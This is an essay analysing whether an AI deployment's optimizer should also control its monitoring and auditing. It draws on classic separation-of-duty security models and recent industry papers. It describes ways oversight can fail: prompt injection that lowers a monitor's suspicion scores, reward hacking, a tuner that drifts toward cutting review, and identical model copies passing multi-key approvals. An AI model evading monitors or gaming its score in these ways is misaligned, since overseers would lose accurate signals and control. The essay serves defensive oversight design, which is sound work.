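# Should the System That Optimizes an AI Deployment Also Audit It?

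## What does it mean for one system to both optimize and audit?

An organization that deploys an AI system keeps adjusting it for as long as it runs. Engineers tune the system to answer faster, cost less or complete more of its tasks. They or their colleagues also check it for harmful behavior and unauthorized actions. Most such systems now use a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. Companies connect the model to their data and to tools that can take actions, such as issuing a refund. A model that uses these connections to carry out multi-step tasks is called an agent.

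Tuning an agent and checking it both rely on records of what the agent did, and software now does much of both jobs. A company can therefore give both to one program, team or supplier with little extra effort. Computer security has formal models for keeping certain duties separate. Large AI developers have agreed under a White House accord to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). But a checker can be separate in one respect and not in another, so the terms need careful definition.

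An *optimizer* is whatever changes an AI deployment to raise a performance score. It can be a training process, a program that rewrites instructions, or the people who run either. A *monitor* watches the agent's behavior as it happens and flags or blocks some of it. For example, a filter might hold back a reply that contains another customer's address. An *auditor* checks, afterwards or at intervals, whether the agent and its monitors behave as the organization claims. For example, a reviewer might read last month's conversations to count the addresses the filter missed. An arrangement is *combined* if the optimizer also controls the monitoring or the auditing, and *split* if it can control neither.

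### An invented example

An invented company's customer-support agent handles a million conversations a month about orders, deliveries and refunds. An automatic tuner edits the agent's prompts (the standing instructions that accompany every conversation) and chooses which of several models answers each request. A monitor gives each conversation a suspicion score and raises an alarm if the score is above a set threshold. Human reviewers read the conversations that trigger alarms, plus a random 1% of all conversations, or 10,000 a month. Suppose 2,000 of the million contain something seriously wrong, such as a refund that company policy forbids.

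The company could also let the tuner set the alarm threshold and the share of conversations randomly selected for review. Technically, these are two more numbers in a configuration file, and both affect cost.

### What an optimizer changes

Each part of the example has real counterparts. The deepest change is to the model itself. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that the food-delivery business Keeta retrains on the agent's failed conversations. Over five rounds, failures confirmed by inspection fell from 6.42% to 1.97% of test conversations, compared with 4.60% for the commercial model that Keeta set out to replace. The agent's median reply time was also 27.7% shorter than the commercial model's.

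Other optimizers leave the model alone and change the prompts, tool definitions or code around it. Yoo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems*, built one at the data company Snowflake. Its coding agent reviews the history of earlier attempts and tries out changes on the live system before making revisions. On a set of data-engineering tasks, it raised the share solved from 59.1% to 77.4%. A router saves money by predicting, for each request, the cheapest model likely to give an acceptable answer. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) puts the price gap between a single provider's cheapest and most expensive models at a factor of ten to a hundred.

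Alarm thresholds also matter at a million conversations a month, because even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms. A monitor's *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. With 998,000 harmless conversations, a rate of 1% produces 9,980 false alarms a month. If the monitor also catches 1,600 of the 2,000 bad conversations, 86% of its alarms are false, and the company pays people to read them. A higher threshold might cut the rate to 0.1%, leaving 998 false alarms, but the monitor might then catch only 900 of the bad conversations. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a wasted review, and the tuner's score may include only the wasted reviews.

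Tuning a monitor is acceptable in itself. In *MAS-Guard* (2026), an AI agent rewrites the instructions of safety filters to make them more accurate while keeping the false-positive rate at or below 1%, but it cannot modify the code that computes accuracy and the false-positive rate. In *AutoTuneBench* (2026), an AI agent tunes response time by editing a single file of the software that runs a model. The paper similarly prevents the agent from changing the timing and correctness tests, because the agent "optimizes whatever the measurement layer rewards".

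That remark describes the condition for *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the measured objective without doing what the designers intended. The invented tuner would be reward hacking if it raised the agent's satisfaction score by passing every angry customer to a human colleague. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) describe this trade-off at the financial company Nubank in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*. Transferring hard cases or frustrated users raises satisfaction with the AI but lowers the share of problems solved without a human. They track both numbers, so they would see that share fall if satisfaction rose this way.

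Some engineers propose a combined arrangement that puts all of this, including the checking, into one loop. *Taming Uncertainty via Automation* (Moshkovich and Zeltyn, 2025) describes a pipeline at IBM Research that records an agent's behavior, samples the records, detects problems and traces their causes. When confidence is high, the pipeline automatically changes the prompts, thresholds, guardrails or even the underlying model. The paper illustrates the pipeline but reports no measurements, so it is evidence that people want to build such systems but doesn't establish how well they work.

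### What oversight consists of

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight as a loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene. The loop can take seconds, as when an operator overrides one bad output, or weeks, as when a developer notices a drift across many outputs and retrains the model. In a live deployment, the loop needs five things.

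An audit first needs records. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, recommends keeping logs of prompts, tool calls, policy decisions and costs that accept only additions and reveal tampering. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), the European Union's AI Act requires organizations that deploy high-risk systems to keep logs, provide human oversight, monitor the systems and report incidents.

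Detection comes next, usually in stages that take progressively more resources. The system in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) starts with probes, small classifiers that run on a model's internal activity. The later stages are a model that reviews behavior, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and finally human responders. These stages check only the traffic that passes through them, and somebody chooses which traffic that is. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites an incident in which OpenAI's internal models caused harm at the AI company Hugging Face, and which the monitors missed because they did not run on the cybersecurity tests involved.

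In testing, unlike detection, the tester picks the situations. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) distinguishes between fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, which stress-tests the model. A *held-out test* is one whose items and results the organization keeps from the optimizer. For example, the organization might set aside 500 sample conversations that the hypothetical tuner never receives and whose scores never guide the tuner's choices.

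Investigation turns an alarm into a finding. At Keeta, one stage writes up the suspicious conversation with evidence for each conclusion. An independent reviewer then challenges the write-up and gives a verdict of bad, expected or inconclusive. A further stage checks whether the fault came from the model, its instructions, a tool or the inspection.

The last requirement is the power to stop the agent. *SoK* lists measures short of a full shutdown, such as pausing the agent's tools, requiring human approval and revoking its credentials. Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

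If the invented company lets its tuner set the threshold and the review share, the tuner gains control over detection and the supply of cases for investigation. Control over recording, testing and the power to stop does not change. Optimizing and auditing can therefore be combined to different degrees, even before considering who or what the optimizer is.

### Seven ways to be the same

An optimizer and an auditor can share any of seven things. The invented company could separate any one of them and leave the other six shared.

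| In common | What that means | How to separate this alone |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The model checks its reply inside the session in which it wrote it | Start a new session of the same model with only the finished transcript |
| Model | The agent and the auditor run on the same underlying model | Run the audit on another model, with the tuner still writing the audit's instructions |
| Objective | One score governs both tuning and checking | Run the same tuning program twice, once to raise satisfaction and once to match human reviewers' verdicts |
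| Access rights | The tuner can edit the monitor's settings | Withdraw that permission, with one team still administering both programs |
| Team | The same people tune and audit | Give the audit to another team and leave the tuner's permissions unchanged |
| Vendor | One supplier provides both products | Buy the monitor elsewhere, with the same team operating both products |
| Payer | The department that gains from tuning also pays for the audit | Have the company's insurer pay, with the tuner's vendor still doing the audit |

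Real systems combine these kinds of separation in different ways. At Keeta, an external model inspects the conversations, so the deployed model never judges its own, and a person approves each release. But inspection, retraining and release are all part of one company's improvement process. At Nubank, the separation of objectives is easy to overlook because the same tool is used for both. Yoo and colleagues used GEPA, an automatic prompt optimizer, to improve agents. Gupta and colleagues used it on their judges, the models that grade the agent's conversations, to make them agree more with human analysts. One judge's accuracy rose from 58% to 73%.

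An optimizer and an auditor can have separate access rights even if they share everything else. *From Proposal to Verified Effect* (2026) describes a framework in which the optimizer may revise an agent's instructions but cannot touch the credentials, policies, approvals or promotion process that the framework uses to judge the result, even when both run on shared infrastructure. The paper's comparison did not run the optimizer, so this restriction is still untested.

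The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) divides a checker's independence into three kinds. Technical independence means the checkers did not build the software and preferably use separate tools. Managerial independence means they work in a separate organization from the developers and choose what to examine. Financial independence means the developers do not control the checkers' budget. The council found that the Johnson Space Center's safety office had managerial independence, since it reported to the center's director, outside the Shuttle program, but lacked financial independence, since part of its funds came from that program. NASA's current guidance, *SWE-141*, requires all three kinds for independent checks of software on the agency's most critical projects and excludes any checker that belongs to a company associated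 with the developer.

Air Force representatives told the council's committee that the further the checking team was from the daily work, the longer its findings took to reach the developers. One person can also hold more than one role. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who uses a diagnostic program and also oversees it, correcting its errors and reporting patterns to others.

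### Three separate worries

Combining the two jobs could weaken oversight through a bad incentive, contaminated evidence, or shared blind spots. These problems have different causes, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

One worry is that the optimizer benefits from auditing less. If each review costs the invented company $2, cutting the random sample from 10,000 conversations to 1,000 saves $18,000 a month, which improves the tuner's score if that score includes cost. The larger sample contains about 20 bad conversations on average and the smaller one about two, so in roughly one month in seven the reviewers would find none. Some ways of reporting would make this look like progress. Jiang and colleagues divide confirmed failures by all conversations in the period, including those that never received a full inspection, and describe the result as a lower bound. A smaller inspection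 budget can therefore lower the figure even when the agent's behavior hasn't changed. They avoid this problem by comparing versions of the model on a fixed set of cases.

People also face pressure to check less. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly, and the National Research Council observed that tight deadlines and budgets can press managers to reduce checking when they should increase it. But running fewer checks does not always weaken an audit. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) estimates from a replay of logs that incremental evaluation, which reuses earlier results, would cut the number of checks from 28,044 to 8,537. A cost report would not distinguish this kind of saving from one that weakens the audit.

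Contamination concerns the *audit signal*, meaning any score, alarm or finding that a monitor or auditor produces. Suppose the invented company gives its tuner the failures from those 500 test conversations. The tuner adds instructions that fix them, and the score climbs. The agent may have improved, but the 500 conversations can no longer measure by how much, because the agent has been tuned on them. This can happen without a bad motive, and it also happens when an outside auditor passes every finding to the tuner in full. But feeding findings back is also useful. In *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025), support staff rate the AI's suggestions while they serve customers. A human expert and a model then review the ratings for conflicts, and the developers feed the ratings back into training.

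The usual remedy is to set some cases aside for evaluation. Jiang and colleagues draw training failures and evaluation cases from separate sources. Yoo and colleagues use three sets. The optimizer has full access to the first and can use only the scores from the second to guide its search, while the final results come from the third. In their tests on a benchmark of payment questions, an agent tuned by GEPA answered 47.3% of the training questions correctly and 39.3% of the held-out ones. The untuned agent also did worse on the held-out questions, with 16.0% correct compared with 20.7% on the training questions, so a good part of GEPA's gap is probably due to the held-out questions being harder. The agent tuned by Yoo and colleagues' own optimizer had a gap of four points, no larger than the untuned agent's.

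The optimizer and the auditor share a blind spot when both miss the same thing, which engineers call a *common-mode failure*. The invented agent might misread a clause of the refund policy and turn away customers who qualify. If the monitor runs on the same model, it may misread the clause too and pass every wrong refusal. This can happen without a conflict of interest or a leaked test. Jiang and colleagues use an external model for this reason, arguing that a model that diagnoses its own failures would reinforce its own errors. Their design still has some overlap, because the same inspection procedure finds failures for training and helps grade the next version, though on different cases. A type of failure that the procedure cannot recognize could escape both times, unless the separate simulation test, which checks whether a refund or cancellation actually took place, catches it.

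Related models can agree because they make the same mistake, so high agreement between them doesn't by itself show that a verdict is correct. After Gupta and colleagues tuned one judge's instructions, two OpenAI models that followed them agreed at 0.95, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. A smaller OpenAI model with the same instructions matched the human analysts' verdicts 82% of the time. The National Research Council saw the same problem in human teams, where checkers inside the developer's company are prone to the developers' omissions because they work in the same culture. Where checkers had to share the developers' tools, the council advised testing those tools separately, in case a fault in the tool was hiding a fault in the software.

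## What does computer security say about separating duties?

A company that decides to keep its tuner away from the monitor's settings still has to enforce that decision. Computer security specialists have worked on such enforcement since the early 1970s, first for military computers and later for banks and accounting departments. They wrote their rules for human users and conventional programs, and some fit an AI deployment much better than others.

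### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share computers. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) identified the main danger as a malicious user, someone with legitimate access who writes a program to get around the machine's controls. It recommended a *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program, and allows the attempt only if the user running the program has permission.

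A reference monitor only controls access. It could block the invented company's tuner from editing a file, but it couldn't check whether a refund was justified. The monitor described earlier evaluates whether actions like that are sensible.

Anderson sets out permissions in a table with a row for each user or program that acts and a column for each thing it might act on. The invented company's table could look like this, with the alarm threshold and the review share both counted among the monitor's settings:

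| | Agent's prompts | Monitor's settings | Conversations | Alarm log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Read | None | Read, add | None |
| Tuner | Read, write | None | Read | None |
| Monitor | None | Read | Read | Add |
| Monitoring team | Read | Read, write | Read | Read |
| Auditor | Read | Read | Read | Read |

These permissions create a split arrangement. The combined version of the example changes only one cell, the tuner's entry under the monitor's settings, to "read, write".

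Anderson sets three requirements for a checking mechanism: nobody can tamper with it, every access goes through it, and it is small enough for people to analyze and test completely. A Honeywell computer of the time, the HIS 635, failed the second requirement. Its hardware confined each user's program to that user's own area of memory, but programs relied on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the confinement switched off, so some accesses escaped the check. Treating the operating system itself as the checking mechanism would fail the third requirement, because with its supporting software it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to analyze completely.

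A permission check on the monitor's settings can meet all three requirements, because it can be a short program that the tuner cannot edit and that handles every change to the settings file. A large language model cannot meet the size requirement, because it contains billions of learned numbers and nobody can test it on every possible conversation. So a company shouldn't have a language model decide whether the tuner may change a setting when a few lines of ordinary code can do it.

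The requirement that every access be checked is also a useful standard for behavior monitors. In the Hugging Face incident, a more accurate monitor would not have helped OpenAI if it had skipped the same tests.

### Two keys

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. One of them, separation of privilege, is that a lock that requires two keys is safer than a lock that requires one. If different people, programs or organizations hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. Banks use this principle for safe-deposit boxes. *Separation of duties* applies the same idea to work, so that no single party may both complete a sensitive task and approve or check it.

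The invented company could require two keys for any change to the alarm threshold: a proposal from the tuner and an approval from the monitoring team. If the tuner proposes the higher threshold from the earlier example, the monitoring team can weigh the reduction in false alarms against the 700 more bad conversations the monitor would miss. The company still benefits from the tuner's information about costs, but the tuner cannot change the threshold alone.

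A program with an empty cell in the permissions table may still be able to gain that permission. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether a user named O'Hara could ever access a certain file. Answering requires checking whether O'Hara has permission now, can change the permissions, can change who may change them, and so on. The tuner has no permission to write to the monitor's settings, but it might be able to edit the permissions table or the script that installs the settings each night. This matters most for optimizers with broad powers, such as Snowflake's coding agent.

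Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend basing access on permission rather than exclusion. If a mechanism blocks everything that hasn't been explicitly allowed, its mistakes usually block something legitimate, and people notice and complain. If it blocks only what it detects as bad, its mistakes let bad things through, and in normal use nobody notices. A monitor that flags suspicious conversations is the second kind of mechanism. A company depends less on that monitor if its payment software also enforces a refund limit, which is the first kind.

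Another of their principles is to minimize the mechanisms that users share, because each one is a possible path for information between them. If the tuner and the auditor use the same database of conversations, a careless query can expose the held-out test results to the tuner. Saltzer and Schroeder treat a violation of any of these principles as a sign of possible trouble that calls for careful review. On their view, combining the two roles needs a specific justification but isn't automatically unsafe.

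### Biba's integrity rules

A permissions table lists each access separately, so it can fail to show how one component indirectly influences another. The tuner writes the agent's prompts, the agent writes its side of the conversation, and the monitor reads the conversation. The tuner can therefore influence what the monitor concludes without changing the monitor's settings.

*Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), by Ken Biba of the research organization MITRE, says a system has integrity if people can trust it to keep to a defined code of behavior, whatever the merits of that code. It compares a direct attack to a knife and an indirect one to poison in someone's food. In an AI deployment, changing the monitor's threshold would be a direct attack, and feeding the monitor misleading conversations would be an indirect one.

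Biba gives every user, program and piece of data an integrity level. Write i(s) for the level of a subject, meaning a user or program that acts, and i(o) for the level of an object, meaning the data or program it acts on. Biba's strict policy has three rules:

- A subject may read an object only if i(s) ≤ i(o), so there is no reading down.
- A subject may write to an object only if i(o) ≤ i(s), so there is no writing up.
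- A subject may call on another subject only if the other's level is no higher than its own.

MITRE's report also describes two looser policies, but Young notes in *Modeling Integrity* that "the Biba model" usually refers to the strict one.

Together, the reading and writing rules prevent information from reaching a higher level than the one where it started, however long the chain of reads and writes. Suppose a subject s reads object A and then writes to object B. The reading rule gives i(s) ≤ i(A), and the writing rule gives i(B) ≤ i(s), so i(B) ≤ i(A). The same holds at each further step.

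Suppose that in the invented company, the monitor, its settings and the alarm log have level 2, while the tuner, the agent, the prompts and the conversations have level 1. The tuner may not write to the monitor's settings, because 2 is greater than 1. The company wants that result, but for the same reason the monitor may not read the conversations. Lowering the monitor to level 1 would let it read them, but then it could no longer write to the alarm log, and the tuner would be allowed to modify the monitor.

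No choice of levels solves this. A monitor is useful because it carries information from untrusted conversations to a trusted alarm log, and the strict policy exists to prevent that movement. Any organization that monitors an AI system therefore has to break the rule against reading down and deal with the resulting exposure.

The exposure is modest for a conventional program. One that counts the refunds in a conversation doesn't follow instructions it finds there. But a language model receives its instructions and the material it is judging as one stream of text. If the agent writes that the compliance team has already approved a refund, that sentence is part of the evidence, but the monitor can also take it as an instruction to stop checking. Security specialists call text planted for this purpose *prompt injection*. Customers could plant it too, since they write part of every conversation.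 Text with the same effect can also arise without anyone planning it, if the tuner happens on wording that lowers suspicion scores.

MITRE's report treats running a program as a form of reading, because the computer has to read the program's instructions to run them. In 1977 this was a simplification to suit the report's model, but it describes a language model almost literally, since anything a language model reads may change what it does next.

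The two looser policies suggest partial remedies. Under the ring policy, a subject may read anything but is responsible for validating what it reads. Under the low-water mark policy, a subject's level drops to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read, so after one conversation the monitor would lose its right to write to the alarm log. MITRE's report calls this behavior "rather disagreeable", because the subject can recover only by starting again. Starting again is easy for a language model, because the company can open a new session for each conversation. Text planted in one conversation then cannot affect the verdict on the next, though the verdict on the conversation that contains it would still be unreliable.

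The report also describes a version of the low-water mark that keeps records without blocking anything. Each piece of data carries a label with the lowest integrity level of anything that could have influenced it. An auditor could use these labels to check whether a proposed threshold is based on verified cases or on conversations the agent helped write.

### Clark and Wilson's rules

Clark and Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, started from accounting instead of military secrets. They wanted to keep a company's records consistent and prevent fraud and error. Young, in *The Clark-Wilson Model*, gives the example of a bank, where the funds at the start of the day, plus deposits and minus withdrawals, should equal the funds at the end.

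The model divides data into two kinds. *Constrained data* are the records whose integrity matters, which in the invented company would include the monitor's settings, the suspicion scores, the alarm log and the refund ledger. *Unconstrained data* are everything else, including what customers and the agent write. A *transformation procedure* is a program allowed to change constrained data, such as the one that updates the alarm threshold. An *integrity verification procedure* checks that the constrained data are in order, as the bank does when it balances its books.

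Nine rules connect these parts. People outside the system satisfy the certification rules, C1 to C5, by examining and vouching for it. The system itself applies the enforcement rules, E1 to E4.

| Rule | What it requires | In the invented company |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Verification procedures confirm that constrained data are valid when they run | A nightly check confirms that every conversation has a score and that reviewers received their 1% |
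| C2 | Someone certifies that each transformation procedure turns valid data into valid data | An auditor tests that the threshold program can only produce values in an approved range |
| C3 | Someone certifies that the assignment of procedures to users separates duties | An auditor confirms that no account can both propose and approve a new threshold |
| C4 | Each procedure writes enough to an append-only log for someone to reconstruct what it did | The threshold program logs the old value, the new value, the proposer, the approver and the time |
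| C5 | A procedure that takes in unconstrained data either turns it into valid constrained data or rejects it, whatever the input | The scoring program gives each conversation a valid score or rejects it |
| E1 | The system lets only certified procedures change constrained data | Nobody can open the settings file and edit it by hand |
| E2 | The system lets users run only the procedures, and only on the data, that a list assigns to them | The tuner may run the prompt editor on the agent's prompts but may not run the threshold program |
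| E3 | The system authenticates every user who tries to run a procedure | The tuner signs in with its own credentials, not those of the engineer who installed it |
| E4 | Only a certifier may change the lists of permissions, and certifiers may not run what they certify | The auditor who certifies the threshold program cannot use it to change the threshold |

Most of these transfer to an AI deployment with little difficulty. C4, C5 and E4 need more discussion.

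**C4** covers the log, which is itself constrained data. The payment software should write the entries, so that the log records the refunds actually issued rather than the agent's account of them. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that a clever attacker who breaks into a computer can also undo the records of the break-in, so the log should also be kept where neither the tuner nor the agent can reach it.

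Reconstructing a language model's decision requires more logged information than reconstructing a conventional program's. The same model can give different answers to the same text, so the log must include the monitor's output as well as the conversation, the monitor's instructions and the exact model version. If the supplier later withdraws that version, an auditor can still read the monitor's output but can no longer rerun the monitor to see how it would have scored a slightly different conversation.

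**C5: untrusted input.** This rule provides a way for untrusted data to enter a trusted record, which the strict Biba policy lacks. A bank's software can apply it to a deposit form by checking that the amount is a number and the account exists. The invented company can check a conversation's format in the same way, but it cannot check that the text won't mislead the monitor. C5 requires certification for every possible input, and nobody can certify a language model's judgment to that standard.

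The company can still apply the rule to the monitor's output. Suppose the monitor can only return a number between 0 and 1, and a short conventional program discards anything else and writes the number to the record. A planted instruction might then produce a wrong score, but it could not make the monitor issue a refund, delete an alarm or alter its own threshold. This guarantee is much weaker than the one Clark and Wilson wanted, but a company can obtain it.

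Rejection also works differently than at a bank, which returns a faulty form to the customer. If the scoring program drops conversations it cannot process, the agent's conversations can escape scrutiny by being garbled or too long, so rejected conversations should go to human reviewers. If the program rejected 0.5% of the million conversations, the reviewers would have 5,000 more to read each month, a 50% increase over the random sample alone.

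Clark and Wilson's rule E4, which separates certifiers from users, is the closest thing in this literature to an answer on whether an optimizer should audit itself. They state the principle behind it more broadly, saying that a person who can create or certify a procedure may not run it on real data. Any change to the procedures therefore takes at least two people. A tuner that changed the alarm threshold with a program it had certified itself would break the rule.

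But E4 lets people certify programs they wrote, as long as they can't run them. A programmer could write a payment program and certify it, provided that someone else makes the payments. That may be enough to prevent accounting fraud, since the programmer gains little without access to the money. In an AI deployment, the tuner writes the agent's prompts and the agent runs them, so a tuner could approve its own changes and still comply with E4. The audit the company most needs is a check on those changes by someone other than the tuner.

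Simon and Zurko (1997) found in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* that Clark and Wilson's model is weak in practice because it does not record who certified what, so a security administrator has to remember this and enforce the rule by hand. They add that administrators rarely repeated the equally laborious task of deciding who may run which procedure, so the original permissions stayed in place.

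Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, discusses a case closer to AI, a payment process in which software prepares, approves and issues checks without human decisions. Some specialists had argued that one program could then do all three steps, as long as its programmer didn't use it in production. Sandhu disagreed and proposed keeping three programs and letting no single programmer modify all of them. This separates duties among the people who write the software, instead of among the people who carry out the steps. At the invented company, the same rule would bar any one tuner, engineer or coding agent from modifying all three of the agent, its monitor and the program that approves changes to both.

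### Static, dynamic and history-based separation

A company that wants to separate duties also has to decide how strictly to do it. The simplest form is static separation, under which no one who holds one role may ever hold the other. In Simon and Zurko's example, nobody in a purchasing department who is allowed to create orders may ever approve them. The invented company could apply static separation by barring everyone with permission to edit prompts from the audit team. Simon and Zurko consider this too rigid for most organizations, where people often have good reasons to fill in for one another.

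Dynamic separation lets the same person hold both roles but restricts when they can use them. In the simplest version, a person cannot act in both roles at once. Sandhu (1988), in *Transaction control expressions for separation of duties*, proposed a finer version that works case by case, and the 1990 paper illustrates it with a payment voucher. A clerk prepares the voucher, a supervisor approves it, and a different clerk issues the check. The voucher lists the role required for each step, and the system replaces each role with the name of the person who performs the step. After Tom prepares the voucher and Dick approves it, the list reads "Tom, Dick, clerk". If Tom then tries to issue the check, the system blocks him because his name is already on the list. He can still issue checks for vouchers that other clerks prepared.

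Sandhu observed that this works for a voucher, which is finished after a few steps, but not for a bank account, whose history has no limit. After hundreds of entries, the bank would soon run out of clerks who hadn't touched the account. So clerks never change an account directly. They complete a voucher, which then changes the account. The invented company's alarm threshold resembles the account, since people may adjust it for years. The company could allow changes to the threshold only through a request form that names a proposer, a tester and an approver, who must be three different people.

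History-based separation restricts what a person may do based on what they have already done. Suppose an engineer tunes the agent in March, joins the audit team in April and then reviews the March version. The engineer never held both roles at once, so a check on current roles would miss the conflict. Simon and Zurko define a history-based form in which a person may hold both roles at once, and even perform every step of a task on different occasions, but may not perform all the steps on the same item. Under this rule, the engineer could audit a colleague's version but not the March one.

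Brewer and Nash's Chinese Wall policy (1989) uses a person's history to limit what they may read, rather than what they may do. They designed it for financial analysts, who must not use one client's secrets to advise a competitor. The University of Texas at Austin's *The Chinese Wall Policy* explains that a person may read a file only if it belongs to a company whose files they have already read, or to a company that has no conflict of interest with any of the companies whose files they have read. An analyst may start with either of two competing banks, but after reading one bank's files can no longer open the other's.

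This policy suits the problem of contaminated tests. The company could treat its tuning conversations and its held-out test as two competitors, so that an engineer or program that has read one can never read the other. For a language model, though, the record of what has been read has to follow the model rather than the account. If the company trains a model on the held-out conversations and then opens a new account for it, the account's history is empty but the model's weights still reflect the test.

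### What the US government requires

NIST, the US standards agency, lists separation of duties as an official control, AC-5, in its catalog *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). The control is for systems where a breach would have moderate or high impact. According to STIG Viewer's *Separation of Duties*, which reproduces the text, an organization must identify and document the duties it will separate and set access permissions to match.

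The organization chooses which duties to separate, so a company could comply in full without ever listing tuning and monitoring as a pair. The accompanying guidance does specify that security staff who administer access control should not also administer audit functions. In the invented company, the administrator who grants the tuner its permissions would therefore not control the logs of how the tuner used them. The guidance, as reproduced in Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, also advises organizations to look across whole systems, because violations can span several of them. For example, a tuner and a monitor from different suppliers might each have sensible permissions, while one engineer has an administrator's account on both.

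AC-5's stated aim is to reduce the risk of abuse "without collusion", and its guidance lets organizations divide functions among different individuals or roles. Both the aim and the guidance are worded with assumptions about people.

### Where AI strains the assumptions

Clark and Wilson's model assumes that a procedure stays the same after someone certifies it. Keeta retrains its agent repeatedly, and an automatic tuner might edit prompts every day. Conventional software separates procedures from data fairly clearly, but a prompt acts as both. If prompts count as part of a procedure, daily edits require about 30 new certifications a month under rule C2, but if they count as data, the tuner can change how the agent handles refunds without anyone certifying the change.

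Testing each new version of the agent helps, but it isn't certification in the original sense. Anderson was skeptical of "tiger teams", groups that test a system's security by trying to break in, because a team's failure to break in doesn't show that the system is secure. Likewise, passing every test doesn't show that a new version of the agent is secure. The company can rely less on such tests by keeping the important limits outside the model. For example, if the payment software rejects any refund above $200, an auditor can certify that software once, and the limit holds however often the tuner rewrites the prompts.

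Fraud is still possible under separation of duties, but, as Simon and Zurko explain, a dishonest employee must find an accomplice, which raises the risk of exposure. Clark and Wilson suggested choosing the people for each task at random, so that accomplices would end up working together only by chance. If one of 19 possible approvers is an accomplice, a random choice picks that person about 5% of the time.

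Copies of a language model can make the same mistake without colluding. A misleading sentence that causes one copy to propose a bad refund may also cause another to approve it, with no message between them to intercept. Choosing the approver at random from 19 accounts gives little protection if all 19 run the same model as the proposer. The security models can't predict how often similar language models fail together, so that has to be measured.

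**Distinct identities.** All of these rules work by comparing names. Anderson's reference monitor assumes that the system has correctly identified every user, and Sandhu's voucher system refuses Tom because his name is already on the list. Suppose the company replaces Tom, Dick and Harry with three accounts that run the same language model. The system finds three different names and issues the check. The accounts satisfy every rule, including E3, since each signs in with its own credentials, and C3, since no account performs two steps. But one deceptive invoice could now be enough to pass all three steps, which is what a second key should prevent.

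Simon and Zurko addressed a simpler version of this problem, in which one employee may have several accounts. They grouped all the accounts that belong to one person and separated duties between people instead of accounts. A company could likewise register all accounts that run on the same underlying model as a single user, and the voucher system would then refuse the second signature. The company would need to know which model each supplier uses, even when a supplier sells another developer's model under its own brand or switches models without notice.

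## Does combining the two create a reason to weaken oversight?

Permissions can stop a tuner from changing a monitor's settings, but they don't explain why it would change them for the worse. The invented company's tuner is a program that doesn't want a bonus and has nothing to hide. The reason to expect trouble lies in how the company scores it, and the argument has four premises:

1. Oversight costs money and time, and those costs reach the optimizer's score at once.
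2. Much of the benefit never reaches that score, because the harm that oversight prevents would have come later or fallen on someone else.
3. The optimizer keeps the changes that raise its score.
4. In a combined arrangement, the optimizer can change the amount of oversight.

If all four hold, the optimizer will tend to cut oversight even where the oversight is worth more than it costs.

Oversight can weaken this way without anyone being greedy. Suppose the tuner changes one setting at random every night, keeps the change if the score rises and reverses it if the score falls. If less review raises the score, the company will end up with less review. A department head chasing a bonus might reach the same result faster.

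The most doubtful premise is that the score doesn't include the benefits, since that depends on what the company chooses to count. An example with invented numbers shows how much of the benefit has to be missing from the score.

### What the tuner's score leaves out

In another version of the invented company, 200 of the million monthly conversations are harmful, instead of 2,000. The monitor is a language model that costs $0.002 per conversation to run. It catches 80% of the harmful conversations it reviews and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Each false alarm takes $2 of a human reviewer's time. Each harmful conversation that the monitor misses costs the customer and the company a combined $300.

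| Per month | Review everything | Review 10% | Review nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the monitor | $2,000 | $200 | $0 |
| False alarms | $20,000 | $2,000 | $0 |
| Harmful conversations caught | 160 | 16 | 0 |
| Harmful conversations missed | 40 | 184 | 200 |
| Cost of missed harm | $12,000 | $55,200 | $60,000 |
| Total cost | $34,000 | $57,400 | $60,000 |

Full review costs about $22,000 and averts $48,000 of harm, so the company and its customers are together better off with it. (Reading the 160 genuine alarms would add $320, which the table leaves out.)

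Let φ be the share of the harm that reaches the tuner's score. Full review is worth φ × $48,000 to the tuner and costs it $22,000, so the tuner keeps review on only if φ is above about 46%. φ could easily be lower. If customers bear half the harm, and 60% of the company's half is discovered before the company computes the month's score, φ is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. Each cut of ten percentage points in the share reviewed then improves the score by about $760 a month. The gain is the same for every cut, so the score is highest when nothing is reviewed.

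False alarms make up most of the cost of review. A monitor with a false-positive rate of 0.1% and the same catch rate would cost about $4,000 a month, and the tuner would keep it at any φ above roughly 8%. Making a monitor more precise therefore also gives the tuner less reason to switch it off.

Even a tuner that counts all the harm can wrongly switch off review if it learns from short trials. In a trial of 1,000 conversations, switching off review saves about $22. Such a trial contains 0.2 harmful conversations on average, and about 82% of trials contain none, so the change usually appears to save money without causing harm. A tuner that acts on each trial separately would therefore usually choose wrongly, though it could find the true cost by averaging over thousands of trials.

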